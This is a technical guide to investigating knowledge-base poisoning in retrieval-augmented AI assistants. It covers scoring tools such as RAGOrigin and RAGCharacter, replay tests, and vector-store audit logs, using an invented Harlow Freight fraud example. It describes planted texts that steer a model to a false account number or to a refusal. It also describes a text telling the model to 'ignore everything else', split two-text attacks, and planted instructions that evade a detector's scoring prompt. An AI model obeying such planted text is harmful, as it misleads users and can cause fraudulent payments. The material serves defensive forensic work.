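RAGOrigin gives each text *u* in the scope three scores. Embedding similarity, ES, is the similarity between the text and the question that the vector store already uses for ranking. The other two come from a small "proxy" language model that the investigator runs, by default Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. Let *w_1* to *w_a* be the tokens of the question *q*, and *r_1* to *r_b* the tokens of the reported answer. Then

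$$\mathrm{SC}(u)=\frac{1}{a}\sum_{j=1}^{a}\log P(w_j\mid u,\,w_{<j})$$

$$\mathrm{GC}(u)=\frac{1}{b}\sum_{j=1}^{b}\log P(r_j\mid u,\,q,\,r_{<j})$$

Semantic correlation, SC, measures how well the proxy model predicts the question from the text. It helps when the embedding model ranks an irrelevant text too highly. The generation score, GC, measures how likely the reported answer is when the text is the only source. Both are averages of log probabilities, so values nearer zero mean a better prediction. A GC of −0.5 corresponds to a typical probability of about 61% per token, and −4.5 to about 1%.

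The three scores have different scales, so RAGOrigin converts each to a z-score, the number of standard deviations above or below the average for the scope:

$$z=\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}$$

The responsibility score, RS, is the mean of a text's three z-scores. Here is an example for Harlow Freight, with K = 2, a scope of four texts, and invented values for SC and GC.

| Text | ES | SC | GC | RS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
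| Planted page | 0.96 | −1.0 | −0.5 | 1.49 |
| Genuine invoice page | 0.80 | −2.0 | −4.5 | −0.01 |
| Third-ranked text | 0.55 | −3.0 | −4.0 | −0.83 |
| Fourth-ranked text | 0.49 | −2.0 | −5.0 | −0.65 |

The planted page's ES, for example, is 0.26 above the average of 0.70. The standard deviation is 0.19, so its z-score is 1.37. The invoice page is also fairly similar to the question, but it makes the wrong account number unlikely, and its RS falls to about zero.

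Finally, RAGOrigin splits the scores into two groups with k-means clustering, a standard method that assigns each score to the group with the closest average. It labels the texts in the higher-scoring group as poisoned. In the example, that group contains only the planted page. The investigator does not have to set a threshold or guess how many texts the attacker planted.

Zhang and colleagues tested versions of RAGOrigin with parts removed, using Natural Questions and nine attacks. When they kept only one of the three scores, the highest false positive rate rose from 3% to between 10 and 15%, depending on the score, while false negative rates stayed at 2% or less. A version that searched only the top-K texts did much worse, missing 35 to 80% of the poisoned texts in six of the nine attacks, though it missed none in the other three.

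The missed texts probably ranked inside the top-K. The accuracy figures for most of the six attacks are what one would expect if nearly all five retrieved texts were poisoned. K-means still had to split them into two groups, and the lower-scoring group counted as clean. Under the Phantom attack, the version missed 80% of the planted texts, equivalent to flagging one in five. A logged top-K can therefore contain every chunk responsible for an answer and still be a poor set to analyse with this method, because it has no clean texts for comparison.

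### How RAGOrigin compares with other detectors

In all, Zhang and colleagues tested RAGOrigin against fifteen attacks on seven datasets. In the main experiments, they collected 100 successful attacks of each type on each of five question sets, again with five planted texts per question and K set to 5. False positive rates were at most 3%, and false negative rates were below 1%. Neither rate exceeded 2% when they merged three knowledge bases into one with 16.7 million texts, and neither exceeded 1% on a set of open-ended questions.

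The comparison below covers five attacks on Natural Questions that aimed at a specific false answer and four that aimed at a refusal. Each range gives the lowest and highest rates among those attacks.

| Method | False positives, false-answer attacks | False negatives, false-answer attacks | False positives, refusal attacks | False negatives, refusal attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
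| Embedding norm | 9–11% | 37–88% | 9–28% | 100% |
| Adapted Poison Forensics | 44–50% | 0–9% | 11–44% | 0–1% |
| RAGForensics | 4–5% | 0–1% | 0–2% | 61–80% |
| RAGOrigin | 0–3% | 0% | 0–1% | 0% |

RAGForensics did well when the attacker wanted a false answer but missed most of the texts that caused refusals. After the researchers removed the texts it flagged, the refusal attacks still worked 68 to 93% of the time.

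In one example, a planted text repeated a question about elephants, then told the model to ignore everything else and reply that it could not provide false or misleading information. The checking model in RAGForensics described the text as a restatement of the question and the refusal as a standard disclaimer, and labelled the text clean. RAGOrigin caught it because all three of the text's scores were much higher than those of the clean texts. When an operator is investigating an unexplained refusal, a clean result from RAGForensics does not rule out poisoning.

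Perplexity measures how unexpected a text's wording is to a language model. It can expose planted text that contains strings of near-gibberish, which some attacks use to raise a document's ranking. On HotpotQA, a perplexity detector caught every Phantom text. But fluent planted text looks ordinary, and on Natural Questions the detector caught nothing. The threshold there was the highest perplexity among 1,000 randomly chosen clean texts, so a few odd but genuine texts may have set it too high. In the RAGForensics experiments, Zhang and colleagues also tried a lower threshold, which only 10% of clean texts exceeded. On HotpotQA, it still missed 46% of the texts from PoisonedRAG's simpler form. It caught all the texts from the form that uses the retriever's parameters, but also flagged 80% of the clean texts retrieved alongside them.

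The embedding norm is the length of a text's vector. Some attacks produce unusually long vectors to exploit ranking by dot product. An attacker who puts the question in front of a false statement doesn't need a long vector, and the planted text's norm looks normal.

The adapted version of Poison Forensics groups the texts by their embeddings and flags the group closest to the reported answer. It finds nearly all the poison but wrongly flags up to half the clean texts. This result is weak evidence about Shan and colleagues' original method, which they designed for training data. ContextCite and AttriBoT, two general tools for estimating which parts of a prompt influenced an output, had error rates of 24 to 52% in the same setting.

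Zhang and colleagues also tested a method that needs no special software. They changed the system's prompt so that the model would explain which retrieved texts it had used. For wrong answers caused by PoisonedRAG, the explanations rarely named clean texts, but they left out 17 to 33% of the poisoned ones. They are therefore useful for finding suspect texts but unreliable for ruling texts out.

### Reading the error rates

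All these percentages refer to the texts that the tools examined, not the whole knowledge base. Since the perplexity detector flagged nothing on Natural Questions, its accuracy equals the share of examined texts that were clean. This share was 57% for the simpler form of PoisonedRAG, so about 43% of the examined texts were poisoned.

A real investigation may involve only one planted page. If the scope has ten texts, nine of them clean, and a 2% false positive rate still holds, the expected number of clean texts flagged is 9 × 0.02 = 0.18, or about one every five or six investigations. That is manageable if a person reads each flagged text before deleting it. It is less certain that the rate would hold, because the RAGForensics experiments used 5 to 40 planted texts per question, and one RAGOrigin experiment used 5 to 50.

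The same team developed RAGForensics and RAGOrigin and produced the figures for both. Its results against RAGForensics are fairly persuasive because the team was reporting the failures of its own earlier work. The near-perfect scores for RAGOrigin deserve more caution until other researchers have tested it on attacks they designed themselves.

### Attacks designed to avoid RAGOrigin

Zhang and colleagues tested RAGOrigin against an attacker who knows exactly how it works. They tried adding one of three things to the poisoned texts: a relevant clean passage to dilute the scores, poisoned text meant for another question, or a string of characters optimised to lower SC and GC. They did not try to lower ES, because a less similar text would also be harder to retrieve. False positive rates rose to at most 4%, and false negative rates to at most 3%.

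Another attack splits the deception between two texts. The first states that Tim Cook is Apple's chief executive in 2024, that Sam Altman holds the post in 2026, and that the current year is 2024. The second instructs the model to answer only for 2026. The model answers correctly if it receives only the first text, but the attack works when it receives both. This could defeat a method that tests each text alone, as the GC score does. RAGOrigin still missed at most 2% of the texts, with a false positive rate of up to 4%. The researchers placed the target question at the start of each text, which would have kept the two similarity scores high. An attacker who left the question out might be harder to catch, though the texts would also be less likely to reach the prompt together.

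In another test, the planted texts contained an instruction to respond differently if the prompt began with the opening words of RAGOrigin's scoring prompt. This lowered their GC scores, but their ES and SC scores were still high enough to identify them. RAGOrigin found every poisoned text, and its false positive rate stayed at or below 2%.

### Running time and cost

RAGOrigin took 1.3 to 2.2 seconds per reported error, compared with about 1.3 seconds for the system to answer an ordinary question. The researchers ran it on eight NVIDIA A800 graphics processors and 64 AMD EPYC processors, testing blocks and scoring texts in parallel. They put the cost of using GPT-4o-mini at no more than $0.0004 per case. Smaller proxy models also worked, including one with half a billion parameters, so an operator could do the scoring on modest hardware.

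The reviewers for the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy warned that the delay could become prohibitive without parallel processing. This is mainly a concern for operators who want to run the tool automatically on every complaint. In an investigation, even a hundredfold slowdown would mean only about three and a half minutes per case.

### Finding the planted passage within a chunk

A chunk from a staff handbook may contain one planted sentence among several genuine ones. RAGForensics and RAGOrigin flag or clear the chunk as a whole. *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) describes RAGCharacter, a tool that tries to identify the exact characters responsible. It starts from the query and the observed output, finds the responsible chunk in the logged trace, and then looks for a short span within it that best explains the output:

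$$(q,\,y)\rightarrow c^{\star}\rightarrow(\ell^{\star},\,r^{\star})$$

Here *y* is the output, *c\** is the chunk, and *ℓ\** and *r\** are the positions where the span begins and ends. The tool doesn't need access to the language model's parameters. It produces a record for investigators, and the operator decides whether to mask or delete the passage. A precise span could help an investigator compare versions of a page and find the edit that introduced the passage.

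### When nothing is poisoned

RAGOrigin uses k-means to split the texts it examines into two groups and labels the higher-scoring group poisoned, even if every text is clean. Z-scores make this harder to notice because they show only how a text compares with the rest of the scope. An investigator should also look at the raw scores. A top-ranked text with a GC of −4 hardly makes the reported answer likely, whatever its z-score.

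Zhang and colleagues recommend that, before starting the search, the operator ask the language model the same question without any retrieved text. If it gives the same wrong answer, the error probably comes from the model. They tested this on 100 errors from each dataset, all of which had occurred without any attack, and the check correctly identified 97% of them.

This check can miss an honest mistake in a document. If a colleague had mistyped Harlow Freight's account number on the genuine page, the check would point to the knowledge base, because a language model with no documents would not have the number. RAGOrigin would then probably label the page poisoned.

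The check can also miss a real attack. Suppose a blocker document makes the assistant say it has no information about complaints against a supplier. A model with no documents may give much the same reply, because it has no such information either. The 97% figure does not cover this error, because the researchers measured it only on cases without an attack.

### What the search takes for granted

Both tools treat the reported answer as wrong, so someone could report a correct answer as false to get the operator to delete the genuine documents behind it. If a fraudster complained about Harlow Freight's real account number, RAGForensics would look for texts that support that number and flag the invoice page. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that RAGOrigin is open to such "false-flag" reports and recommend that a person verify the results.

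Unintentional inaccuracies are less of a problem. When the researchers paraphrased the wrong answers, as a user working from memory might, RAGOrigin missed no poisoned documents and its false positive rate stayed at or below 3%. It also worked on answers that mixed correct information with the false claim. Rephrasing the questions had little effect, with false negative rates of 2% or less.

The search can begin only after someone has noticed a specific wrong answer. Neither tool can trace untargeted poisoning, in which the attacker causes varied wrong answers instead of a chosen one, because a report of a wrong answer then gives too little information about what the planted text might say. Zhang and colleagues designed RAGOrigin for single questions, not for conversations in which the meaning depends on earlier messages. A question such as "And what is their account number?" doesn't contain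 enough information to repeat the search.

RAGOrigin was also tested on knowledge bases that changed between the wrong answer and the search. In one test, ten relevant texts were added per question, and the tool missed no poisoned texts, with false positive rates at or below 3%. In another, a malicious administrator deleted every text that supported the correct answer, and the tool missed at most 2% of the poisoned texts. Both tests left the poisoned texts in place, but an attacker who has received a fraudulent payment has good reason to remove the poisoned page, and neither tool can flag a text that is no longer in the knowledge base.

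If the first block no longer reproduces the answer and no later block does either, the number of matches stays at zero and never equals half the number of blocks, so under the stopping rule as written, the search would continue through the entire knowledge base. An operator should add a limit, and treat a first block that fails to reproduce the answer as a sign that something has changed since the incident.

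**An unchanged system.** RAGOrigin uses the same embedding model and similarity measure as the application. It worked with several of each in tests, but the search always used the same ones as the application. If the operator has changed the embedding model since the incident, the planted text may fall outside the scope of the search. The stopping rule depends on reproducing the wrong answer, which a new language model may not do. As with the logs, the search should use the affected user's access permissions.

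In the published experiments for both tools, the researchers planted texts, asked questions and traced the results without a realistic dwell time in between. The ten added texts are the nearest equivalent. A page that has been in a company wiki for 200 days may have gone through several edits, a change in how the application splits documents and a model upgrade. The reported error rates do not cover that combination.

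## Replaying the incident with text removed

An execution trace can show that a chunk was in the prompt when the model gave a bad answer, but not that the answer would have been different without it, because the model may have relied on another chunk or on its training. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes text that supports an answer from text that caused it. If a model misreads a genuine page, for example, a search for supporting text may find nothing, even though the page caused the error. The way to test whether text caused an answer is to remove it and see whether the answer changes.

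### The basic test

1. Freeze the recorded prompt, including the operator's instructions, the order of the chunks and any earlier conversation. Use the same model version and settings.
2. Decide what counts as the bad answer before running anything. For Harlow Freight, it could be any reply that contains the false account number.
3. Run the frozen prompt many times and count the bad answers.
4. Remove one suspect chunk, leave everything else as it was, and run the prompt the same number of times.
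5. Compare the two counts, put the chunk back and repeat the test with the next suspect.

Each replay should be repeated because a language model may answer the same prompt differently each time. When the wording varies, a second model can compare the answers, as in RAGOrigin. If the original request led to tool calls, the investigator should replace the tools with dummies, or the replay may repeat a real action, such as a payment. The replay also needs to bypass the semantic cache, which could otherwise return a stored answer.

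Suppose the model gives the false number in 19 of 20 runs of the frozen Harlow Freight prompt. Removing the planted chunk reduces this to 0 of 20, while removing the genuine invoice chunk instead raises it to 20 of 20. The planted chunk caused the false answer, and the invoice chunk, if anything, made it less likely.

### How many runs are enough

Zero bad answers in 20 runs does not mean that the true rate is zero. If the model gives the bad answer with probability *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with the result:

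$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

If the bad output appears in none of 20 replays, the upper bound on its true rate is about 14% at 95% confidence. The bound falls to about 3% for 100 clean replays but is 95% for a single one, so one clean replay is very weak evidence.

The number of bad answers with the chunk in place matters too. Suppose the bad answer appears in five of 20 runs with the chunk and in none of 20 without it. If the chunk made no difference, the chance that all five would fall in the runs with the chunk is about 2.4%. With four bad answers instead of five, the chance is 5.3%, which many investigators would consider inconclusive. Some bad answers are rare even with the full prompt. If one appears in only 2% of runs, it takes 149 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

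Testing many chunks also makes a false alarm more likely. If an investigator tests ten harmless chunks and each has a 5% chance of appearing responsible by luck, the chance that at least one does is about 40%. Testing the most suspicious chunk again with a new set of runs reduces this risk.

### Testing the other explanations

Other changes to the frozen prompt can test explanations that don't involve the suspect chunk.

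| Change | Explanation it tests | Result that favours this explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Remove all retrieved text | The model makes the error unaided | The bad answer still appears |
| Remove an unrelated chunk of similar length | Any change to the prompt disturbs the answer | The bad answer disappears here too |
| Replace the user's message with a plain version of the question | The user caused the output by direct prompt injection | The bad answer disappears although the suspect chunk is still there |
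| Run the same prompt on the previous model version | A model upgrade made the difference | The previous version answers correctly |
| Change the false detail in the chunk to a new invented one | The model got the detail from somewhere else | The answer still contains the old detail |

The last test can also produce strong evidence that the chunk is the source of the false account number. If the investigator changes the number's last four digits in the chunk and the assistant starts giving the altered number, the model is almost certainly taking it from that chunk.

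The run without retrieved text can miss a genuine page with a typo or a blocker document. Its result may also fall between the extremes. For example, if the model gives the wrong answer 30% of the time without retrieved text and 90% of the time with the chunk, the chunk has made an existing weakness much worse, and both the chunk and the weakness need fixing.

None of these tests can determine intent. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) discusses a case where Google's AI Overviews suggested putting glue in pizza sauce because the retrieved text included a joke comment from Reddit. A replay would correctly identify the comment as the cause, but nobody had planted it to mislead Google.

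### Frozen prompts and repeated searches

An investigator can remove a chunk from the frozen prompt or from the knowledge base, and the results may differ. In the Harlow Freight example with K = 2, removing the planted chunk from the frozen prompt leaves only the invoice chunk. Deleting that chunk from the knowledge base and repeating the search also brings in the third-ranked text. If that text is a second planted page, the bad answer returns, and the investigator might wrongly clear the first page. The investigator can also wrongly blame words that didn't cause the bad answer. *Needle-in-RAG* points out that masking part of a stored chunk changes its embedding and therefore its rank. The bad answer may then stop because the chunk is no longer in the top K, even if the masked words didn't cause it.

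Replaying the frozen prompt is therefore the right way to test what caused the recorded answer. Repeating the search shows whether a proposed clean-up works, and the operator should do this after deleting anything.

### How RAGCharacter finds the responsible words

RAGCharacter, the tool from *Needle-in-RAG*, automates the test on a frozen prompt and continues until it reaches a span of a few characters. In the first of two passes, it runs an ordinary RAG request and saves the trace, including the position of every chunk in the prompt. It marks the trace for investigation if the answer overlaps with text in one of those chunks, a check that doesn't require the correct answer.

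The second pass starts from a marked trace and never searches the rest of the knowledge base. To limit the cost, it has a fixed budget for each stage:

1. **Shortcut.** The tool finds the highest-ranked chunk that contains the wrong answer, masks those words and replays the prompt once. If the bad answer disappears, the search ends.
2. **Chunks.** Otherwise, it masks up to five chunks, one at a time. If any chunks contain the wrong answer, it tests only those.
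3. **Sentences.** Within the chunk whose removal weakened the bad answer most, it masks up to five sentences, one at a time. It starts with those that contain the wrong answer, then prefers longer ones.
4. **Phrases.** If no sentence is enough, it tries up to 12 shorter spans, mainly from the two best sentences.
5. **Halving.** It cuts the best span in half up to six times, each time keeping a shorter part that still suppresses the bad answer. It stops before the span falls below four characters.

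The chunk, sentence and phrase stages together take at most 22 masked replays. If the bad answer persists, the tool keeps the mask in place and begins another round, up to three in all. If the model switches to a different wrong answer, the tool targets the new answer.

The tool reports two spans, which can differ. The **attribution span** is the text to show as evidence. The tool chooses it by a fixed rule, and it is normally the words in the chunk that match the wrong answer. The **causal span** is the shortest text the tool found by replay whose removal stops the bad answer.

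In the paper's example, the model answers "Sydney" when asked for the capital of Australia. One retrieved chunk correctly names Canberra, another says Sydney is the largest city but not the capital, and a planted note says the capital is Sydney. The shortcut starts with the highest-ranked chunk containing "Sydney". If that is the accurate chunk, masking the word there doesn't help. Masking whole chunks identifies the planted note. Masking the note's sentences then identifies "Australia's capital is Sydney", and halving that sentence narrows it to the causal span.

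A causal span may be too short to serve as evidence. Masking four digits of Harlow Freight's false account number would stop the assistant from giving the full number, but the planted passage is the whole sentence containing the number. An investigator looking for the edit that introduced the passage should search for that sentence.

As described in the paper, RAGCharacter replays each masked prompt once. When outputs are random, a mask may appear to work by chance, so an investigator should repeat the final comparison at least 20 times.

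### How RAGCharacter performed

The researchers tested the tool on Natural Questions and MS-MARCO with five types of attack. Two were the PoisonedRAG variants with and without access to the retriever. CorpusPoison and GASLITE optimise passages to rank highly, and AbvDecoding writes readable text intended to rank highly and steer the answer. Six models answered the questions: Gemma, Gemma 3, Llama 3, Qwen 2.5, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini.

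The main score is overlap, the number of characters in both the predicted and the true span divided by the number in at least one of them. If the true span has 20 characters and the tool marks those 20 plus five others, the overlap is 20/25 = 0.80, and 20% of the marked text is outside the true span. The table gives averages over the six models.

| Attack | Overlap, Natural Questions | Wrongly marked text, Natural Questions | Overlap, MS-MARCO | Wrongly marked text, MS-MARCO |
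|---|---|---|---|---|
| AbvDecoding | 0.87 | 12% | 0.72 | 18% |
| CorpusPoison | 0.97 | 0.3% | 0.94 | 0% |
| GASLITE | 0.84 | 13% | 0.67 | 23% |
| PoisonedRAG, no retriever access | 0.87 | 11% | 0.80 | 17% |
| PoisonedRAG, retriever access | 0.89 | 8% | 0.76 | 10% |

RAGForensics and RAGOrigin flag whole chunks, so when the true span is a few words, most of what they mark counts as wrong. Their overlaps of below 0.08 on Natural Questions are therefore weak evidence of how good the tools are. The researchers also adapted both tools to pick out a passage within the chunk. On Natural Questions, these versions had overlaps of 0.29 to 0.81 for the four open-weight models, which was still worse than RAGCharacter, but the original developers might have built stronger ones.

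RAGCharacter's scores probably overstate how well it would do on varied real incidents. The attribution span is usually the wording of the wrong answer, so overlaps as high as 0.97 suggest that the true span in the test was usually that wording too. The researchers acknowledge their method may favour attacks that state the false answer openly. They counted refusals as "unknown" and left them out of the traceable cases, so the scores do not cover blocker documents.

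They also left out wrong answers that matched none of the planted ones. With the open-weight models on MS-MARCO, these made up 27 to 48% of all answers. GPT-5-mini declined to answer 88 to 97% of the time and produced a traceable error in 3 to 10% of cases, so its high scores come from relatively few examples. With GPT-4o-mini on MS-MARCO, overlap was only 0.53 to 0.66 for every attack except CorpusPoison.

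### Duplicate and paired texts

Removing one chunk at a time can give the wrong result when planted chunks work together. Let A and B be two planted chunks, with the rest of the prompt unchanged. In the duplicate case, both chunks give the false account number, and either alone is enough for the attack to work. In the paired case, the attack works only if both are present. The table is simplified to the case where each prompt always produces the same answer.

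| Planted chunks in the prompt | Duplicates | Pair |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | Bad answer | Bad answer |
| A only | Bad answer | Correct |
| B only | Bad answer | Correct |
| Neither | Correct | Correct |

If chunks A and B make the same claim, removing only one of them changes nothing, so an investigator who tested only single removals would clear both. The investigator can instead remove every chunk that makes the claim, confirm that the bad answer stops, and then put each one back alone. Each duplicate will bring the bad answer back by itself.

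A genuine document can also act as a duplicate. In an example from Wang and colleagues, one text contains an instruction to reply with a certain release date for a television series, and an ordinary news item gives the same date. Removing either one has little effect because the other is enough to produce the same answer.

When two chunks produce the bad answer only in combination, testing each one alone makes both look harmless, but removing either one stops the bad answer. Removal therefore makes a pair easy to detect, but an investigator may stop after finding one chunk and leave the other in the knowledge base. RAGCharacter has the same weakness because it ends its search as soon as the bad answer disappears. It can also run out of rounds when there are many duplicates. If an attacker has planted five pages that can each produce the bad answer alone, three rounds that mask one span each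 will leave two pages that still produce it.

When an answer depends on a pair of documents, one of them may be genuine. Suppose a genuine page lists a subcontractor's account number, and a planted note says that the company should now pay Harlow Freight's invoices to that subcontractor. The assistant gives the subcontractor's account number only if it receives both. A replay will correctly identify both as necessary, but investigators can tell which one was planted only from their provenance.

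Testing every combination soon becomes expensive. Ten chunks have 45 possible pairs, which would take 900 runs at 20 runs each, and 1,024 possible subsets, which would take more than 20,000. Researchers in machine learning often use Shapley values for this kind of problem. A chunk's Shapley value is the average change in the result when the chunk joins the prompt, taken over every order in which the chunks could arrive. If *v* is the probability of the bad answer, then for two chunks

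$$\phi(A)=\tfrac12\big[v(A)-v(\varnothing)\big]+\tfrac12\big[v(A,B)-v(B)\big]$$

For the duplicates this gives ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = ½, and for the pair ½(0 − 0) + ½(1 − 0) = ½. B gets the same value as A in both cases. Shapley values therefore identify texts that simpler tests miss, but the investigator still needs the individual runs to tell whether the texts were duplicates or a pair.

### Tools that score many texts

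ContextCite estimates the influence of every sentence in a prompt from a limited number of random removals. In each trial it keeps or drops each sentence with equal probability and measures how likely the model is to produce the original answer from what remains. It then fits a simple formula to the results:

$$\log\frac{p(v)}{1-p(v)}\approx b+\sum_i w_i v_i$$

Here *v_i* is 1 if sentence *i* was kept and 0 if it was removed, *p*(*v*) is the probability of the original answer, and *b* is a constant. The weight *w_i* is the sentence's score. The fitting method sets most weights to zero, since usually only a few sentences matter. In one example, 32 trials were enough for a context of 98 sentences. The tool can also score part of an answer, so an investigator could trace just the account number.

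Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on two kinds of prompt injection, handwritten and computer-optimised. It gave the injected text the highest score of any source more than 95% of the time. Zhang and colleagues got much weaker results on nine poisoning attacks, with error rates of 24 to 36% for ContextCite and 30 to 52% for AttriBoT. They blame the tools' reliance on a single measure of each text's contribution.

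The two tests also involved different tasks, and ranking one injected instruction first is easier than sorting every text into poisoned or clean when each question has five planted texts. Duplicates may explain part of the gap. If any one of the five planted texts is enough to produce the bad answer, that answer becomes unlikely only when a trial drops all five. This happens with probability (1/2)⁵, so a set of 32 trials would contain about one informative case on average. Neither group tested this explanation.

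TracLLM is for long prompts with perhaps hundreds of texts. It divides the texts into groups, scores each group, discards the lower-scoring half and splits the rest, repeating until each remaining group is a single text. To find the five most influential of 200 texts, it could begin with ten groups of 20 and would need about 60 group scores, compared with 200 scores if it scored every text separately.

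TracLLM includes two modifications to help with texts that act together. Ordinary Shapley estimates average all the changes a text produces, including many near zero because its partner was absent. TracLLM averages only the largest, for example the top 20%. It can also run several scoring methods and keep each text's highest score, which helps because the methods fail in different situations.

In tests with PoisonedRAG on Natural Questions, TracLLM found 89% of the planted texts. The user sets in advance how many texts it returns, so if the setting is five, for example, it returns five texts even if only one or none is poisoned. An investigator can treat its output as a shortlist for the basic replay test.

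*AttnTrace* (2025) instead uses the model's attention weights, which are internal numbers that govern how much the model draws on each earlier token. It reports significantly better results than earlier methods. But attention weights can mislead. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that simply averaging them worked nearly as well as ContextCite on Llama 3 but quite poorly on another small model, Phi-3-mini. AttnTrace is newer and may not share this problem, but an investigator should confirm the documents it flags by replaying the incident without them.

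The methods need different levels of access, which may decide the choice.

| Method | What it measures | Access to the language model |
|---|---|---|
| Basic replay | How often the bad answer appears | Ability to send prompts and read answers |
| RAGCharacter | Whether the bad answer survives each mask | Ability to send prompts and read answers |
| ContextCite | Probability of the original answer after random removals | Probabilities for a given answer |
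| TracLLM | Probability of the original answer with different groups of texts | Probabilities for a given answer |
| AttnTrace | Attention weights | The model's internals |

Operators who rent a model often cannot get the probabilities or the internals. They could run ContextCite on an open-weight model instead, but the scores would describe that model's behaviour. Counting bad answers over repeated runs is slower, but it estimates the same probability on the model that gave the answer.

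### When the model or the prompt is gone

A provider may have retired the model by the time someone reports the answer. The investigator can run the prompt on a successor, but models differ greatly in how they respond to planted text. In the *Needle-in-RAG* experiments, the simpler PoisonedRAG attack on Natural Questions produced a traceable wrong answer 95% of the time on Gemma and 6% on GPT-5-mini.

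If the successor model gives the bad answer with the chunk but not without it, the chunk can cause the error and probably did so on the old model. If the successor answers correctly both times, the test shows little about the original incident. Running several models from the same period can help. An operator that uses an open-weight model can avoid the problem by keeping a copy of each version, and one that rents its model should run the replays as soon as a complaint arrives.

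If the assembled prompt is missing, an investigator may be able to rebuild it from the logged chunks, the prompt template and the user's question. The investigator may not know the chunks' order or where software cut them off, and should then try each plausible version. When a trace does not record how many chunks reached the prompt, RAGCharacter assumes ten, which could include some that the model never received.

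Before any text is removed, the rebuilt prompt should reproduce the recorded answer. If it does so often, and removing the suspect chunk makes the answer disappear in every plausible version of the prompt, uncertainty about the original wording matters less. If no version reproduces the answer, removing text can't show anything about the cause. The reconstruction may be missing something, such as an earlier message in the conversation or a planted chunk that someone has since deleted.

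## What a vector store records about its own contents

If a trace contains only chunk identifiers, or a replay fails because someone has deleted a chunk, the vector store is the next place to look. Vector stores generally show only the current version of each record, so how much an investigator can learn about earlier contents depends on the product, the operator's settings and, above all, whether anyone made backups.

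### What is in a record

A record for the planted Harlow Freight page might look like this:

```
id:        "wiki-4417-chunk-2"
values:    [0.60, 0.80]
metadata:  text:   "Harlow Freight now uses account ..."
           source: "wiki/suppliers/harlow-freight"
           added:  "2026-03-04"
```

The two values are the planted chunk's vector from the earlier example, scaled to length 1. The metadata is optional, and the sample record in Pinecone's *Check data freshness*, part of the documentation for a hosted vector database, has only an identifier and eight numbers. Any metadata comes from the ingestion software, and anyone else who can write to the store could have changed it. The "added" date above therefore needs to be checked against other evidence.

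The vector itself depends only on the text and the embedding model:

$$v=f_m(t)$$

Here *t* is the text and *m* is the model with its settings. The author, date and source address are not inputs unless the ingestion software adds them to the text. Identical text therefore gets the same vector whether a fraudster or an honest colleague submits it.

The number of values in a vector narrows down which embedding model could have produced it. Jina AI's *Identifying Embedding Models from Raw Numerical Values* describes a classifier that tries to recognise the model from the values alone. The classifier separates different model families much more easily than variants of one model. These clues could help an operator who has an old index and no record of how it was made.

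### Overwrites and the order of writes

Applications usually write to a vector store with an "upsert", which inserts a new record or replaces an existing one. According to Pinecone's *Upsert records*, an upsert to an existing identifier overwrites the entire record, and Pinecone applies the same rule in its newer document indexes. If the person who planted the false account number later upserts the correct one under the same identifier, the live index will contain only a harmless record. A separate update operation changes part of a record, so someone could also replace the text and leave the old vector in place.

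Pinecone does number the writes. In its serverless indexes, every upsert, update or delete gets a log sequence number, which rises with each write to the same namespace (a partition of the index). The application receives this number in a response header. Each query response also has a number, for the latest write that the index has processed. Let *L_w* be the number of the write that added the planted page, and *L_q* the number returned with the employee's query. If

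$$L_q\ge L_w$$

then the search took that write into account. Suppose the planted page was write 4,812 and the query returned 4,815. The page had reached the index by then, but any of the three later writes could have changed or deleted it.

Gaps in the numbers may also be informative. In Pinecone's example, a value of 4 means that the index has performed four writes since its creation. If the ingestion software's log has writes 4,811 and 4,813 but not 4,812, something else probably wrote to the namespace, such as a script with its own API key. The numbers don't show what text was written or who wrote it, and all this works only if the application saved the response headers at the time.

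The number of records in the index is weaker evidence. An update leaves it unchanged, and so does deleting one record and inserting another.

### Audit logs

A vector store's audit log often covers administrative actions but not who wrote a given record. Pinecone's *Security overview* lists the events in its log, which include logins, new and deleted API keys, changes to project members, and the creation or deletion of indexes and backups. Each entry has a time, an outcome and the user, key or service account responsible. The list does not include writing, deleting or searching for individual records. An investigator could learn from the log that someone created an API key the evening before a planted page appeared and deleted it the next morning, but not what they did with the key.

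This log is available only on Pinecone's Enterprise plans, and an organisation owner has to switch it on. According to Pinecone's *Configure audit logs*, the log contains nothing from before it was switched on. Pinecone saves entries about every 30 minutes, and disabling the log loses any entries not yet saved.

Other services can log more. AWS's *Amazon OpenSearch Serverless now adds audit logs for data plane APIs* (2025) announced that customers can record index modifications and search queries through CloudTrail, Amazon's audit service. Customers choose which events to log, so one that logs only writes may be able to find out who changed an index but not who searched it.

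Wanger (2026), in *VectorSmuggle*, compared seven products using their vendors' documentation:

| Product | Log of access to the store |
|---|---|
| Pinecone, Weaviate | Yes |
| Qdrant, Milvus | Available, but not on by default |
| pgvector | Depends on the PostgreSQL database it extends |
| Chroma | No |
| FAISS | Not applicable, since it is a software library |

None of the seven vector stores had a built-in way to verify where a stored vector came from, or a tamper-evident history of changes made after ingestion. Wanger develops software meant to fill this gap. The survey is also coarse, since Pinecone gets a plain "yes" even though its listed events leave out changes to records. An operator can find out more by writing, overwriting and deleting a dummy record, then checking what appears in the log.

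### Backups and deleted records

A backup can contain the original text of a record that someone has since overwritten. A Pinecone backup is a static copy of an index. It cannot be searched directly, but customers on the Standard and Enterprise plans can create a new index from it. An investigator should restore the backup as a separate index rather than overwrite the live one.

A series of backups can also narrow down the date of entry. If a chunk is missing from the backup of 1 March and present in the one of 8 March, it entered the index during that week. With 26 weekly backups, the last of which contains the chunk, an investigator can find the right week by repeatedly testing the middle of the remaining range. This takes at most five restores, because

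$$\lceil\log_2 26\rceil=5$$

The shortcut assumes that the chunk stayed in the index after it was added. If someone removed it and put it back, the search may find the later addition rather than the first. A page added on a Monday and removed that Thursday will not appear in any Sunday backup.

Deleted records sometimes survive for a while even without a backup. Pinecone says its system first puts each write in a durable request log and a memory buffer, and later in immutable files called slabs, which a background process called compaction reorganises. Databases built this way usually add a marker that hides a deleted record, then remove the data when they next merge the files. Until then, the old version may still exist, but a customer would probably need the provider's help to get it and should ask immediately.

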